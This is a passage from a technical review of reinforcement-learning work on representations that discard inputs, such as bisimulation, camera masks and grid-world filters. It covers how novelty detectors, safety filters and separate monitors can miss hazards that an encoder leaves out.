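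This guarantee is closer to what safety requires than a comparison of returns, because an expert may respond to a hazard before it does any harm. *GABRIL* (2025) also relies on the expert, using records of where they looked to guide the network's attention. This could keep the network from discarding cues that the expert's actions don't reveal. For example, a driver may glance at a child on the pavement without braking.

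### Backgrounds that an agent can ignore

Instead of choosing among separate inputs, an encoder can learn to leave out parts of an image. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, do this with a method called deep bisimulation for control (DBC). It takes random pairs of recorded moments $i$ and $j$ and minimises

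$$\Big(\|z_i-z_j\|_1-|r_i-r_j|-\gamma\,W_2\big(\hat P(\cdot\mid z_i,a_i),\,\hat P(\cdot\mid z_j,a_j)\big)\Big)^2,$$

where $\hat P$ is a learned model of the next latent and $W_2$ is a version of the Wasserstein distance that is easy to compute for bell-shaped distributions. The distance between two latents should therefore equal the difference in reward plus the discounted distance between the predicted next latents. If a simulated walker is in the same pose in two images with different videos playing behind it, both differences are zero, and the loss favours giving the images the same latent.

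In simulated control tasks with moving shapes or natural videos in the background, DBC was substantially more robust than methods that reconstruct the image or learn by comparing images. In a simulated highway drive, it learned to ignore clouds, weather and the time of day.

Whether discarding information about the weather harms generalisation depends on the test environment. If rain changes only the image, ignoring it does no harm. On a real road, rain also lengthens braking distances, so an encoder that ignored it would represent dry and slippery roads the same way.

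DBC can also merge more states than the bisimulation metric allows. The metric uses the largest difference over all actions, but DBC compares only recorded actions, which come from the agent's own policy as it improves. Once the kitchen robot always puts bowls on the rack, DBC's loss encourages merging a hot hob with a cold one, even if the reward includes a penalty for melted bowls. Zhang and colleagues also train the encoder with the loss for predicting returns, which could keep the two states distinct as long as the training data include bowls on the hob.

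Reusing the same encoder for a new reward has a similar limit. A latent trained for walking might also work for running, since both depend on the legs' positions and speeds, but it would fail for a task that depends on the video. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) describes the choice as a spectrum from reusable representations that may store distracting details to representations specialised for one task.

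Designers can also teach an agent what to ignore by varying it in simulation, a technique called domain randomisation. Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020) combined this technique with the DBC loss in *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, and transferred a reaching policy from simulation to a real robot arm without further training. The variations had to change features that also vary in the real world and do not affect the reward or the dynamics, but they didn't have to look realistic. If the robot has to reach a red target, for example, changing the target's colour would make the images inconsistent with the reward.

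Mozifian and colleagues prove that a variation is valid if the altered problem is bisimilar to the original. This makes the condition for safe discarding explicit, but a designer could still discard the wrong information. For example, a designer who randomises every colour in a simulated kitchen, including that of the hob's indicator light, trains the robot to ignore the light. If every simulated hob is cold, the altered kitchen is bisimilar to the original, so the variation counts as valid.

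Using fewer inputs can also make a controller less vulnerable to faulty sensors. Pacelli and Majumdar (2018), in *Task-Driven Estimation and Control via Information Bottlenecks*, computed a small set of task-relevant variables and a controller that acts only on these. Their approach made controllers more robust to unmodelled measurement errors in theory and in simulations, including one of a spring-legged runner heading for a goal. *Learning Task-Driven Control Policies via Information Bottlenecks* (2020) applies the same principle to learned policies.

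Discarding a sensor reading can help a controller generalise when the sensor drifts. If a linear controller multiplies the reading by 0.1 and the sensor drifts by 5 units, the action is off by 0.5, while a controller that doesn't use the reading is unaffected. In such a test the sensors change but the physical problem stays the same, so the discarded variables remain as unimportant as before.

### Holes in new places

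A safety test in a small grid world gives some of the clearest evidence that reduced observations can prevent harm. *CROP* (Altmann, Ritz and colleagues, 2023) trained agents to reach a goal without stepping into holes. Agents gained 50 points for reaching the goal, lost 1 for each step, and lost 50 for stepping into a hole, which also ended the episode. The agents trained on one layout, and the researchers then moved the holes.

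The full observation consisted of all 63 cells of the grid. The researchers compared it with three reduced versions:

- **Radius:** the 25 cells of a 5-by-5 square centred on the agent.
- **Action:** the four cells the agent could step into next.
- **Object:** the distance and direction to the nearest wall, free field, hole and goal, a total of eight numbers.

Agents with each type of observation learned to solve the training layout. In the new layout, agents with the full observation scored no better than −50, and a map of their preferred actions shows them heading into the nearest hole. Agents with any of the reduced observations reached the goal by the shortest path. The results are averaged over eight training runs per observation type.

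When trained on only one layout, an agent that sees the whole grid can learn which way to go from each location without learning that holes are dangerous. The reduced observations show the agent its immediate surroundings instead of its absolute position, so the same rule for avoiding a hole applies wherever the hole is.

However, all three filters still showed nearby holes, because the researchers designed the filters by hand and knew what the agent had to avoid. The experiment therefore supports removing information about the layout, but it doesn't test removing information about hazards. The radius filter shows only two cells in each direction, so a hazard that moves three cells per step could reach the agent without first appearing in its observation.

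Further tests in mazes without holes show that the choice of filter matters too. When Altmann and colleagues trained agents on one 11-by-11 maze and tested them on 100 others, the radius and action filters helped, but agents with the object filter or the full observation showed signs of overfitting. When they trained on 100 random mazes of that size, only the radius filter gave good results. The action filter left out so much information that agents learned slowly.

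### Fewer abstract states for longer journeys

*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) presents a theory of why a coarse abstraction can help with larger problems. It uses a version of the children's game of hot and cold, in which an agent searches an infinite grid for a hidden goal. The agent never sees its position, only whether its last move took it closer (warm) or farther away (cold). To find the goal efficiently, it only needs to remember the last few moves and signals, from which it can work out the goal's general direction.

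The researchers calculated the best actions for every recent history that could occur when the agent started within three steps of the goal, then started it 50 steps away. The agent made many mistakes when it remembered only one or two steps, and did much better with four. With longer histories it got worse again, because many of the sequences it met had never occurred near the goal, and it had to choose at random when it met them.

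Two sources of error produce this U-shaped curve. A coarse abstraction merges situations that call for different actions, and a fine one creates abstract states that the agent never visited in training. Under the paper's assumptions, the term for unvisited states grows as

$$\frac{N-1}{T+N-1},$$

where $N$ is the number of abstract states and $T$ the number of training steps. With 1,000 training steps, this is about 1% for 11 abstract states and 50% for 1,001.

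The analysis covers only changes in starting position. The rewards, the transitions and the observations for each state stay the same, so an irrelevant feature can't become a hazard, even on a longer route.

The paper's guarantee also gives little weight to rare situations. Let $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_p$ be the errors that the abstraction introduces into rewards and transition probabilities. Even without any difference between training and testing, the bound on the lost return is

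$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{d}\Big(\|\varepsilon_r\|_d+\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\varepsilon_p\|_d\,V_{\max}\Big),$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible return. The sum covers two distributions $d$, which give how often the optimal policy and the agent's policy visit each state and take each action, and each error is an average weighted by these frequencies.

Suppose that both policies spend 0.1% of their time in a hazardous state and that the abstraction is completely wrong about what happens next, which counts as an error of 2. With $\gamma=0.9$, the hazard adds

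$$10\times2\times0.45\times0.002\,V_{\max}=0.018\,V_{\max}$$

to the bound. An abstraction can therefore merge the hazardous state with a harmless one and still have a guarantee within 2% of the highest possible return. Mustakim and Lehnert present this tolerance as an advantage, because it allows much smaller abstractions than worst-case definitions do. For a rare but serious hazard, it is a weakness.

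Even for task performance, a small abstraction depends on the agent having seen the relevant cues in training. In another example, a sign at the start shows whether the agent should go left or right. Three abstract states are enough for journeys of any length, but the agent fails if it was trained only on journeys that start with one of the two signs.

### Masks for robot cameras

Recent work applies the same idea to robot arms. Parekh, Culbertson and Losey (2026), in *TransMASK*, multiply a robot's state vector $s$ by a learned matrix $M$ and train the policy on the result, using only the ordinary behavioural cloning loss:

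$$z=Ms,\qquad \tfrac12\,\|\pi(Ms)-a\|^2.$$

The state vector contains image features, the robot's own position and a bounding box for each object. The weights in each row of $M$ must sum to 1, so giving one feature more weight leaves less for the others. If one entry is an object's position and another is a noisy copy of it, putting the weight on the accurate entry gives a lower loss. During training, the weights for distracting objects and the background moved towards zero.

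In simulation, the arm had to pick up a block, push it or rotate a cube while other objects lay nearby. At test time, the researchers changed the table, the lighting and the blocks' appearance. Every method lost at least 45% of its performance. TransMASK did best except in one pushing test, where a method trained in both scenes did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. On a real arm, with a white sheet over the table, TransMASK clearly outperformed ordinary behavioural cloning but was only modestly ahead of the method that had come closest in simulation, which had again trained in both scenes.

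The size of the improvement is uncertain. The abstract gives at least 30% over the baselines under changed conditions, while the list of contributions gives about 9%.

Harm was not part of the evaluation, which counted successful attempts. Parekh and colleagues also restrict the problem to distractors that stay irrelevant. They write the state as $s=(\mu,\eta)$, where $\mu$ is relevant and $\eta$ is not, and assume that the expert's policy satisfies

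$$\pi^*(\mu,\eta)=\pi^*(\mu,\eta')$$

for all permitted values of $\eta$. A footnote excludes clutter that gets in the way of grasping. Without that exclusion, the position of a distracting block could determine whether the arm hits it.

After training, the mask is the same for every input. Parekh and colleagues chose a fixed mask because one that adapts to the input gives irrelevant features another way to influence the policy. But a masked block then stays masked even if it rolls into the arm's path. Similarly, the noisy copy of a position might be useful if the more accurate sensor failed.

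Other filters choose what to remove while the robot is running. *BYOVLA* (2024) alters image regions judged irrelevant to the task before a vision-language-action model receives the image, which mainly reduces distraction. Visual token pruning, which researchers have applied to robot and driving models, removes some of the image patches, or tokens, that a model would otherwise process, mainly making computation faster.

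A filter that works at run time could restore a cue when it becomes relevant, but this depends on how the filter measures relevance. A filter based on the instruction "put the bowl on the rack" may treat the hob as background. One based on the policy's own attention will tend to remove cues that the policy never learned to use. For example, if a model divides the kitchen robot's image into 256 patches and keeps the 64 with the highest scores, it will discard an indicator light that fits into one patch unless that patch ranks in the top quarter.

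Success rates measured with ordinary clutter would not reveal this problem. A proper test would be to place a hazard among the things the instruction doesn't mention and count how often the robot touches it, with and without the filter.

### Success at a new task and safety at a new task

Safety may generalise differently from task success, so these studies can't use task success to measure safety. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained agents to imitate either a teacher that ignored safety or one that took it into account. They then measured how closely the agents matched their teachers on training tasks and new ones.

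In one experiment, a simulated quadcopter had to fly to a target. One safe teacher avoided forbidden regions, and another was trained to cope with the worst disturbances, such as gusts. In another experiment, a language model filled in customer records, and the safe teacher also followed rules such as warning the user about invalid email addresses. The table shows average imitation errors, which can be compared only within the same experiment.

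| Experiment | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control | ignores safety | 1.36 | 33.76 |
| Linear control | copes with disturbances | 2.16 | 4,018.10 |
| Quadcopter | ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Quadcopter | avoids forbidden regions | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Quadcopter | copes with disturbances | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Customer records | ignores safety | 15.77 | 16.93 |
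| Customer records | follows safety rules | 16.48 | 25.94 |

The differences were small on training tasks, but on new targets the quadcopter's error was six to eight times as large with a safe teacher as with the teacher that ignored safety.

This can happen, for example, when an obstacle stands halfway to the target. If the target moves slightly from left to right, the direct route turns by a small angle, but the shortest safe route may switch from one side of the obstacle to the other. A network that has learned from a few targets can interpolate between direct routes, but averaging a route to the left of the obstacle with one to the right produces a route into it.

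For linear systems, Slutzky and colleagues make this precise with the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the controller and the change in the task that causes it. Under certain conditions they prove that

$$\operatorname{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}})\ \ge\ \frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\,\big(2+4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|\big)}\ \operatorname{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}}).$$

$K_{\text{safe}}$ and $K_{\text{unsafe}}$ give the best controller for each task with and without protection against disturbances. $A$ and $B$ describe the system as before, $R$ sets the penalty on actions, and $\alpha$, at most 1, measures the alignment between the directions in which these matrices are strongest or weakest. If $\alpha$, $\|B\|$ and $\|R^{-1}\|$ are all 1, the factor is $1/(6\|A\|)$. At $\|A\|=0.05$, the safe controller is at least 3.3 times as sensitive to the task as the unsafe one. At $\|A\|=0.25$, the factor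 is 0.67, so the theorem doesn't show that the safe controller is more sensitive. In simulations, however, it was consistently more sensitive.

These results are not evidence that encoders discard safety cues. The agents in the linear and quadcopter experiments observed the full state and still had trouble with new tasks, so a robot that becomes unsafe in a new task may have an adequate latent representation. The study also measured imitation error rather than accidents, and a large error need not lead to a crash.

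But it weakens the safety case for discarding information. A mask that raises success on a new table from, say, 50% to 60% has made the easier part of the behaviour generalise. Most of these experiments did not separately measure whether the robot also keeps clear of hazards on the new table.

### What has to stay the same

The studies in favour of discarding information have similar designs, even though they involve quite different agents.

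| What the agent ignored | What changed at test time | Did it stay irrelevant? | What was measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's own past positions | The network drove instead of the expert | Mostly, though history also contains useful information | Collisions and interventions |
| Background videos, clouds | The background | Yes | Task performance |
| Absolute position and distant cells | The positions of the holes | Yes, because nearby holes stayed visible | Return, with a large penalty for falling |
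| Distance to the goal | The starting position | Yes | Wrong moves |
| Table, lighting, distracting objects | The table, the lighting and the blocks' appearance | Yes, because obstructive clutter was excluded | Task success |

In each case, a misleading pattern stopped holding while the feature's actual effect stayed the same. A brake light never gives a driver a reason to brake, however well it predicts braking in a recording. By contrast, removing the floor mats changed the effect of the spill beneath them. The block in the maze became relevant because the safety constraint depended on it, although the planner's objective did not.

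Parekh and colleagues' notation makes the difference clear. Their condition requires the expert's action to be the same for all values of the ignored feature $\eta$. For safety, what has to stay the same is the set of safe actions:

$$\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(\mu,\eta)=\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(\mu,\eta')$$

for all values of $\eta$ that can occur together with $\mu$ during deployment. The first condition can hold when the second fails. The hob's heat is an example if the expert always has room on the drying rack.

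Discarding a feature therefore helps if its relevance is stable and can do harm if its relevance changes. A designer can't tell which is the case from how well the feature predicts actions or rewards in training. The brake light should have been removed even though it predicted the driver's actions almost perfectly, and the spill should have been kept even though it predicted nothing. The designer needs other information, such as the results of an experiment that varies the feature under the new conditions, or the fact that the mats can be taken away.

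## Can an agent notice a novelty that its representation leaves out?

A designer who doesn't foresee the removal of the floor mats could still give the robot a way to recognise that something about the building is new, so that it slows down, stops or calls for help. Recognising that an input differs from those seen in training is called out-of-distribution detection. Many detectors for learned agents use the latent as input, so they may miss a new situation if the encoder dropped the feature that makes it new.

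### How detectors score novelty

A simple score is the distance to the nearest familiar example. *The Importance of Metric Learning for Robotic Vision* (2019) stores the latents of all training images $y_i$ and computes, for a new image $y$,

$$n(y)=\min_i\|E(y)-E(y_i)\|.$$

If this exceeds a threshold, the image counts as novel. Classifiers can instead use what *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) calls a familiarity score. An example is the highest probability that the network assigns to any known category, so an image that fits no category well gets a low score.

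World models allow two more. In an ensemble, several networks with different random starting weights learn to predict the next latent from the current latent and action. They usually agree where they had plenty of data and disagree elsewhere, so their disagreement can serve as a novelty score. The robot can also wait one step and compare the predicted latent $\hat z_t$ with the latent $z_t$ that the encoder computes from the new observation:

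$$e_t=\|z_t-\hat z_t\|.$$

The delivery robot on the bare floor has an encoder that gives corridor A the same latent with and without a spill. The distance to the nearest training latent is therefore the same in both cases, as is the ensemble's disagreement, because the ensemble receives identical inputs. Both scores will be low, since the robot drove down this corridor throughout training. The prediction error also stays low until the robot starts to slip, then rises if the latent contains the robot's position or speed. Prediction error can therefore reveal a dropped cue through its consequences, but the alarm is of little use once the robot is already falling. If the consequences never reach the latent, as with the overheating tank, no monitor that has only latents and actions can detect them.

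The first two scores fail under *feature collapse*, in which an encoder maps unfamiliar inputs to familiar latents. This can happen because the encoder drops a cue, or because it represents the right kind of feature but only in versions that appeared in training. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes an encoder and decoder that reproduce an unseen maze with the agent and goal in the correct places but with the walls of a maze from training. A planner that uses this latent could send the agent into a wall that is visible in the image.

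### What image classifiers showed

Researchers studied this in image recognition before they studied it in robots. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built a classifier that can run backwards, so its last layer still contains everything in the image. The layer has one part $z_s$ with a score for each of 1,000 categories, and a remainder $z_n$ that plays no part in the classification. They took the scores from one image and the remainder $\tilde z_n$ from another, and ran the network $F$ in reverse:

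$$x_{\text{new}}=F^{-1}(z_s,\tilde z_n).$$

The new images looked like the second image but had exactly the same category scores as the first, so any familiarity score based only on those scores would be the same for a new image and the first image. The network was about as accurate as standard ones, and a search on an ordinary network also found images that approximately matched in this way. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem to the usual training loss, which encourages the scores to contain information about the label but doesn't encourage the network to use every feature that distinguishes the categories.

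These images are artificial, and a robot may never encounter anything like them. The missing content was still present in the remainder. In a simpler test with points on two spheres, a second classifier trained on the remainder did not have the same weakness. A detector that used the whole layer might therefore have succeeded where one that used only the scores could not.

A follow-up paper, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019), tested a common form of robustness training, in which classifiers are trained to ignore small, harmless perturbations. It reports that this training made classifiers more likely to give the same answer when a change to an image altered its true category.

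In 2022, Dietterich and Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis, that novelty detectors built on deep networks respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A classifier of cats and dogs may flag a picture of a toaster because it contains no fur or ears, without representing anything about toasters. Such a detector may therefore miss a hazard added to a familiar scene. A kitchen with a red light on the hob still contains the familiar dishes and cupboards, so it may score as familiar. The detector might flag missing floor mats more readily than a spill, if its features represent the mats at all.

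*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) examines the hypothesis in image anomaly detection. It concludes that methods relying only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies made up of truly new features when a pretrained encoder captures those features poorly. It recommends adding new features to the detector's model, which again requires access to more than the original latent.

### Predictions that return to familiar scenes

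Collapse can also happen in a world model's predictions. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car whose training data never showed it entering a rectangular danger zone. The world model predicted that a car driving into the zone would jump to a safe position elsewhere. A safety filter trained on such predictions would rate the manoeuvre as safe.

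Ensemble disagreement may not reveal such novelty over longer predictions. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found that, in the widely used Dreamer type of world model, disagreement reflects uncertainty about individual steps but not the error that builds up over many steps. Predicted sequences tend to drift towards latent states that are well supported by data, where disagreement falls even as the predictions move further from what would really happen.

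One remedy is to check whether the robot could reach a predicted latent from its current one. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on real transitions to estimate how far a predicted latent is from those reachable in one step. In two simulated navigation tasks, its score was higher for a wrong prediction than for a correct one up to 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which is useful but far from reliable. The method can flag a car that jumps across the map, but it would not flag a reachable, ordinary-looking corridor from which the spill is missing.

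Hansen and Wang are more optimistic, because they regard such errors mainly as a shortage of data in particular situations, which makes them predictable. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks from a benchmark of 210, which contains 427 hours of video. They then tested three scores that need no labels. One turns the predicted latent into an image and encodes it again:

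$$u_r=\|\hat z-E(D(\hat z))\|.$$

The others measure how much the prediction changes while the model generates it, and how much it varies between random seeds. On about 9,000 held-out sequences from the training tasks, each score had an absolute rank correlation of about 0.8 with how bad the prediction was.

Complete feature collapse could still make $u_r$ miss a novelty. If the encoder represents an unfamiliar maze as a familiar one, decoding and re-encoding the latent should change little. In practice the collapse was evidently incomplete. On the ten tasks left out of training, the average $u_r$, adjusted for the amount of motion, was 3.86, and it fell to between about 1 and 1.5 when Hansen and Wang retrained the whole model on recordings of those tasks. But an entirely new task is a large change. A smaller one, such as a new light in a familiar kitchen, is much harder for such a score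 to detect and closer to the hazards at issue here.

### A filter that treats unfamiliar predictions as failures

Seo and colleagues added an uncertainty measure to the latent safety filter that Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy introduced. They trained an ensemble of five networks (ten for the simulated car) that each predict a probability distribution for the next latent. The novelty score $u$ is the entropy of the averaged distribution minus the average entropy of the individual distributions. It is zero when every network predicts the same distribution, even if that distribution is wide because the outcome is random, and high when the networks make confident predictions that differ.

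The filter then treats high uncertainty as if it were a failure. It replaces the failure score $\ell(z)$ with

$$\tilde\ell=\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. This is negative if the classifier recognises a failure or if $u$ is above the threshold $\epsilon$. Because the safety value looks ahead, the filter can steer away before the robot reaches an unfamiliar situation. Conformal calibration on ordinary runs sets $\epsilon$. In the block task described below, at least 95% of ordinary runs should exceed it in no more than 5% of their steps. This limits false alarms, but it doesn't guarantee that the filter detects any particular share of novelties.

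None of the simulated car's 1,000 training runs entered the forbidden area, so the danger was wholly unfamiliar in this test. The filter detected 95% of unsafe states when the novelty score was ensemble disagreement, 87% when the score was based on how common the latent and action were in the training data, and 56% when it was based on the latent alone. Seo and colleagues attribute the last figure to feature collapse, in which predictions about unfamiliar situations end up among familiar latents, so the detector also needs to use the action that led there.

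In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The table gives results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success without failure | Failure | Neither | Share of time the filter intervened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Known failures and ensemble disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
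| Known failures and total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

Adding ensemble disagreement cut failures by a third, but one run in five still failed. The version in the last row, which also counts randomness in the outcome as uncertainty, had slightly fewer failures but left more than a quarter of runs unfinished. Seo and colleagues also used a real robot arm that played Jenga to replay 50 recorded runs in which the tower had collapsed. The filter with ensemble disagreement prevented more of the collapses than the one without it.

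If even the filter's fallback action has an uncertainty above $\epsilon$, the robot halts and asks for human help. In the Jenga task, it carried on when the target block had a new colour, which was a harmless change, but halted when the scene looked very different from the training images.

The filter can flag a novelty only if it affects the ensemble's inputs, which are the latent and the action. It can flag an unusual action, such as shoving a block sideways, or a scene that changes the latent enough to make the ensemble uncertain. It can't flag an object that the encoder leaves out, because the ensemble receives the same latent and action as before. It also can't flag the owner's request about the antique glasses, because the request doesn't make a glass's movement harder to predict. Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbances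 or visual distractions appear. They also warn that a prediction can be wrong even where the ensemble is confident.

### Confident and wrong

*When World Models Lie* gives an example in which a simulated car learned to avoid an obstacle from 1,500 runs, and the researchers then added a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast. Disagreement among the networks in Seo and colleagues' ensemble stayed below the threshold until the car crashed, and it was no higher inside the zone than outside. The networks had all learned from the same data, so they made the same wrong prediction.

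The paper's own filter uses the prediction error $e_t$ instead. From recent errors it sets a radius $q$, and then assumes the worst safety value within that distance of the predicted latent:

$$\bar V=\min_{\|z-\hat z\|\le q}V(z).$$

When the car entered the slippery zone, the errors grew and so did the radius, and the filter steered the car away in time.

The two approaches also differed in 480 runs on a real arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Both prevented many failures when the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan. When the camera images arrived late, the best of the competing filters prevented only half as many failures as the one based on prediction error. In a simulated shelf task, the ensemble led to the fewest failures when the researchers disturbed the world model's timing, but it flagged so many latents as unfamiliar that the robot often stalled.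 Changing the threshold would not solve both problems, because the score was too low in the slippery zone and too high at the shelf.

Prediction error still can't reveal a dropped cue until the cue's effects reach the latent. The slippery zone showed up in the prediction error because the latent contained the car's position, and the car had enough room to recover.

The paper's statistical guarantee gives limited reassurance on this point. With the settings from the shelf task, it says that in at least 95% of runs the error exceeds the radius in at most a fraction

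$$0.2+0.1+\frac{17}{T}$$

of the $T$ steps. For a run of 100 steps, that is 47%. The guarantee concerns errors in the latent, not accidents, and it assumes runs like those used for calibration, which the filter's own interventions can change.

A large error also doesn't show how the robot should respond. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, 2026) uses a world model's surprise to reject readings from faulty sensors, which preserved performance under noise in simulated driving and other tasks. But if a surprising reading came from a real hazard, rejecting it would remove the warning.

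### Abstaining when the choice is close

A robot could also stop when no action is clearly best. *Uncertainty-Aware Policy-Preserving Abstractions with Abstention for One-Shot Decisions*, a 2025 position paper, proposes that an abstraction should preserve both the best action and the decision margin, which is how far that action is ahead of the alternatives. An agent should abstain when the margin is small.

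Preserving margins would fix one weakness of policy-irrelevance, which lets an encoder merge a hot hob with a cold one if the drying rack is always the best choice. Suppose the rack is worth 1 and the hob is worth 0.8 when cold and $-4$ when hot. The rack's margin over the hob is then 0.2 when the hob is cold and 5 when it is hot, so an abstraction that preserves margins keeps the two states apart.

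The bound by Abel and colleagues suggests where to set the threshold in a fixed environment. If merging states distorts each action value by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, merging alone can't produce a margin of more than $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the agent could act when the margin is above 0.2 and abstain otherwise.

But the margin measures confidence only under the rewards and dynamics the agent learned. With the mats down, corridor A was better by 1 whether or not there was a spill, so preserving the margin doesn't require the encoder to separate the two states. On the bare floor, corridor B is better by 29 when there is a spill, but the agent computes a margin of 1 in favour of A and doesn't abstain.

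The position paper describes several open problems. Margins may be hard to compute when there are many possible actions, and agents would have to learn them without knowing the true rewards or the downside of handing over to a person. People may also disagree about how to weigh that downside against the downside of an error.

### A separate monitor on the raw sensors

All these detectors depend on the agent's own latent, so an obvious fix is to add a monitor that doesn't. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that components that share a representation and data can fail together, and that an evaluator's value depends on how independent it is of the system it checks. For example, if a policy and a monitor each miss 10% of hazards, both will miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but up to 10% if they share a blind spot.

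The maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues supports this reply, because a separate encoder given the same camera images kept information about the block that the planner's latent representation had lost. But that encoder had learned from labelled collisions with the block, so the result shows that a second encoder can detect a known hazard but not that it will notice a new one.

A monitor with access to the camera image can help detect new scenes, even if the latent looks ordinary, by measuring how much the decoded image differs from the original. When Hansen and Wang made this comparison, the typical squared error was about 120 times as large on unseen tasks as on familiar ones. They also tested image encoders that other developers had trained on far larger datasets. The best of these reproduced images from both sets of tasks about equally well, so a broadly trained encoder would probably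 preserve the unfamiliar content. But its reconstruction error would no longer signal that anything was new, so a monitor built on it would need another way to decide what is dangerous.

Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) train a world model for two-armed robots on the latents of a large pretrained vision network, and treat high uncertainty in the model's predictions as a sign of failure. Using the pretrained network avoids the information loss of a task-focused encoder, but the method could still miss changes that make the predictions wrong without making them more uncertain.

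A vision-language model can go further as a monitor, because a designer can ask it about hazards in words and add a rule about antique glasses without retraining it. In the symbol test by Kachaev and colleagues, the vision-language model was much better at recognising most signs than the robot model derived from it was at acting on them. The parent model could therefore supply a cue that the robot didn't use, though it would miss many signs itself. This evidence is indirect, because the test used still scenes and known symbols and didn't measure false alarms or delay.

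Monitors that respond to any change in the image are especially prone to false alarms. Suppose an indicator light covers 9 of 4,096 pixels and changes each by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a new poster covers a tenth of the image and changes its pixels by 0.3. The poster adds about 16 times as much to the average squared error as the light, so a monitor with a threshold low enough to catch the light will also stop the robot for the poster. Frequent checks add to the problem. A monitor that checks 15 times a second makes 54,000 checks an hour, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means 54 false alarms an hour.

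Designers can require several alarms in a row, but that slows the response, as did the one-second braking delay that Uber added for the same reason. Computation also adds delay. In *When World Models Lie*, the filter based on prediction error took about 40 milliseconds per step on a fast graphics card, compared with 17 for the ensemble filter, both within the 67 milliseconds available. If a large vision-language model took two seconds to answer, a robot moving at one metre per second would travel two metres before the answer arrived. Before setting off, the robot could still use such a monitor to check whether the mats are in place or the hob is on, but it would need something faster to react to a person stepping into its path.

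## How can a representation be made to keep safety-relevant information, and at what cost?

A separate monitor leaves the agent's own encoder unchanged. Designers can instead train the encoder to keep safety cues, but they need to know which differences between situations matter. They may learn this from past failures, from a person or language model that names the relevant objects, or from a user who states a constraint while the robot is running. If nobody knows, designers can keep more information than the task needs, but this slows learning and makes the agent easier to distract.

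### Labels from past failures

The separate safety encoder in the maze learned from labelled collisions, and only the filter used its latent representation. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) give similar information to the policy itself in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*.

Reward alone may not be enough to make a representation keep safety-relevant information. In one experiment, an agent had to cross an island in a small grid world without stepping into the water. It used a neural-network version of Q-learning and received an image of the whole grid. Early penalties for falling in taught it to give every cell a low value, and it ended up moving back and forth between two or three cells near the start. When the researchers added the distance to the nearest water cell to its input, it learned which cells were risky and reached the goal. The image already showed the water,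 but training on reward had not taught the network to extract a useful measure of danger from it.

Real agents don't receive such a distance, so Mani and colleagues train a second network, the steps-to-cost model, to estimate it. After each episode, they label every state with the number of actions the agent took from there until it reached an unsafe state. If a bowl melts after the sixth action, the state before the fourth action gets the label 3. If the episode contained no unsafe state, every state in it gets the longest label, $H_s$. The network outputs a probability $p_t(s)$ for each label $t$ and minimises

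$$-\sum_{t=1}^{H_s}\mathbf 1[\delta(s)=t]\,\log p_t(s),$$

where $\delta(s)$ is the recorded label, so the loss is small when the network gives that label a high probability. The policy receives these probabilities alongside its usual input. With camera images, the steps-to-cost model works from the image rather than the policy's latent, so it can supply a cue that the policy's encoder drops.

The table compares a standard algorithm for learning under a cost limit, with and without this addition. The figures are averages over five training runs.

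| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hand turning a pen: return | 4,154 | 7,176 |
| Robot hand: pens dropped during training | 6,667 | 4,797 |
| Driving in traffic: success rate | 9% | 47% |
| Driving: cost of collisions during training | 2,715 | 1,997 |
| Reaching goals among hazards: return | 6.25 | 11.63 |
| Reaching goals: cost per 100 steps | 1.61 | 1.49 |

Task performance improved more than safety did, and results varied widely between runs (the success rate in traffic was 47%, give or take 34 points). The agents in these tests received joint positions or laser distance readings. When agents had to reach goals using colour images instead, the addition raised the return from 2.54 to 8.13 and lowered the cost per 100 steps from 2.0 to 1.7.

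Giving the policy a single number, the expected probability of failure under its current behaviour, brought no improvement, but giving it a full distribution helped. The benefit was larger when the model learned from the agent's past policies as well as its current one. Older policies had visited places that the current one avoids, so their records include more of the dangers.

Mani and colleagues also tested whether the steps-to-cost model carries over to a new task. They trained it on a task in which the agent presses buttons in the right order, then froze it and used it to train an agent on a second task, reaching goals. This agent learned faster and met the cost limit sooner than one without the model. But a model trained from scratch on the second task led to better final performance, because hazards are distributed differently in the two tasks. Fine-tuning the old model on the second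 task closed this gap.

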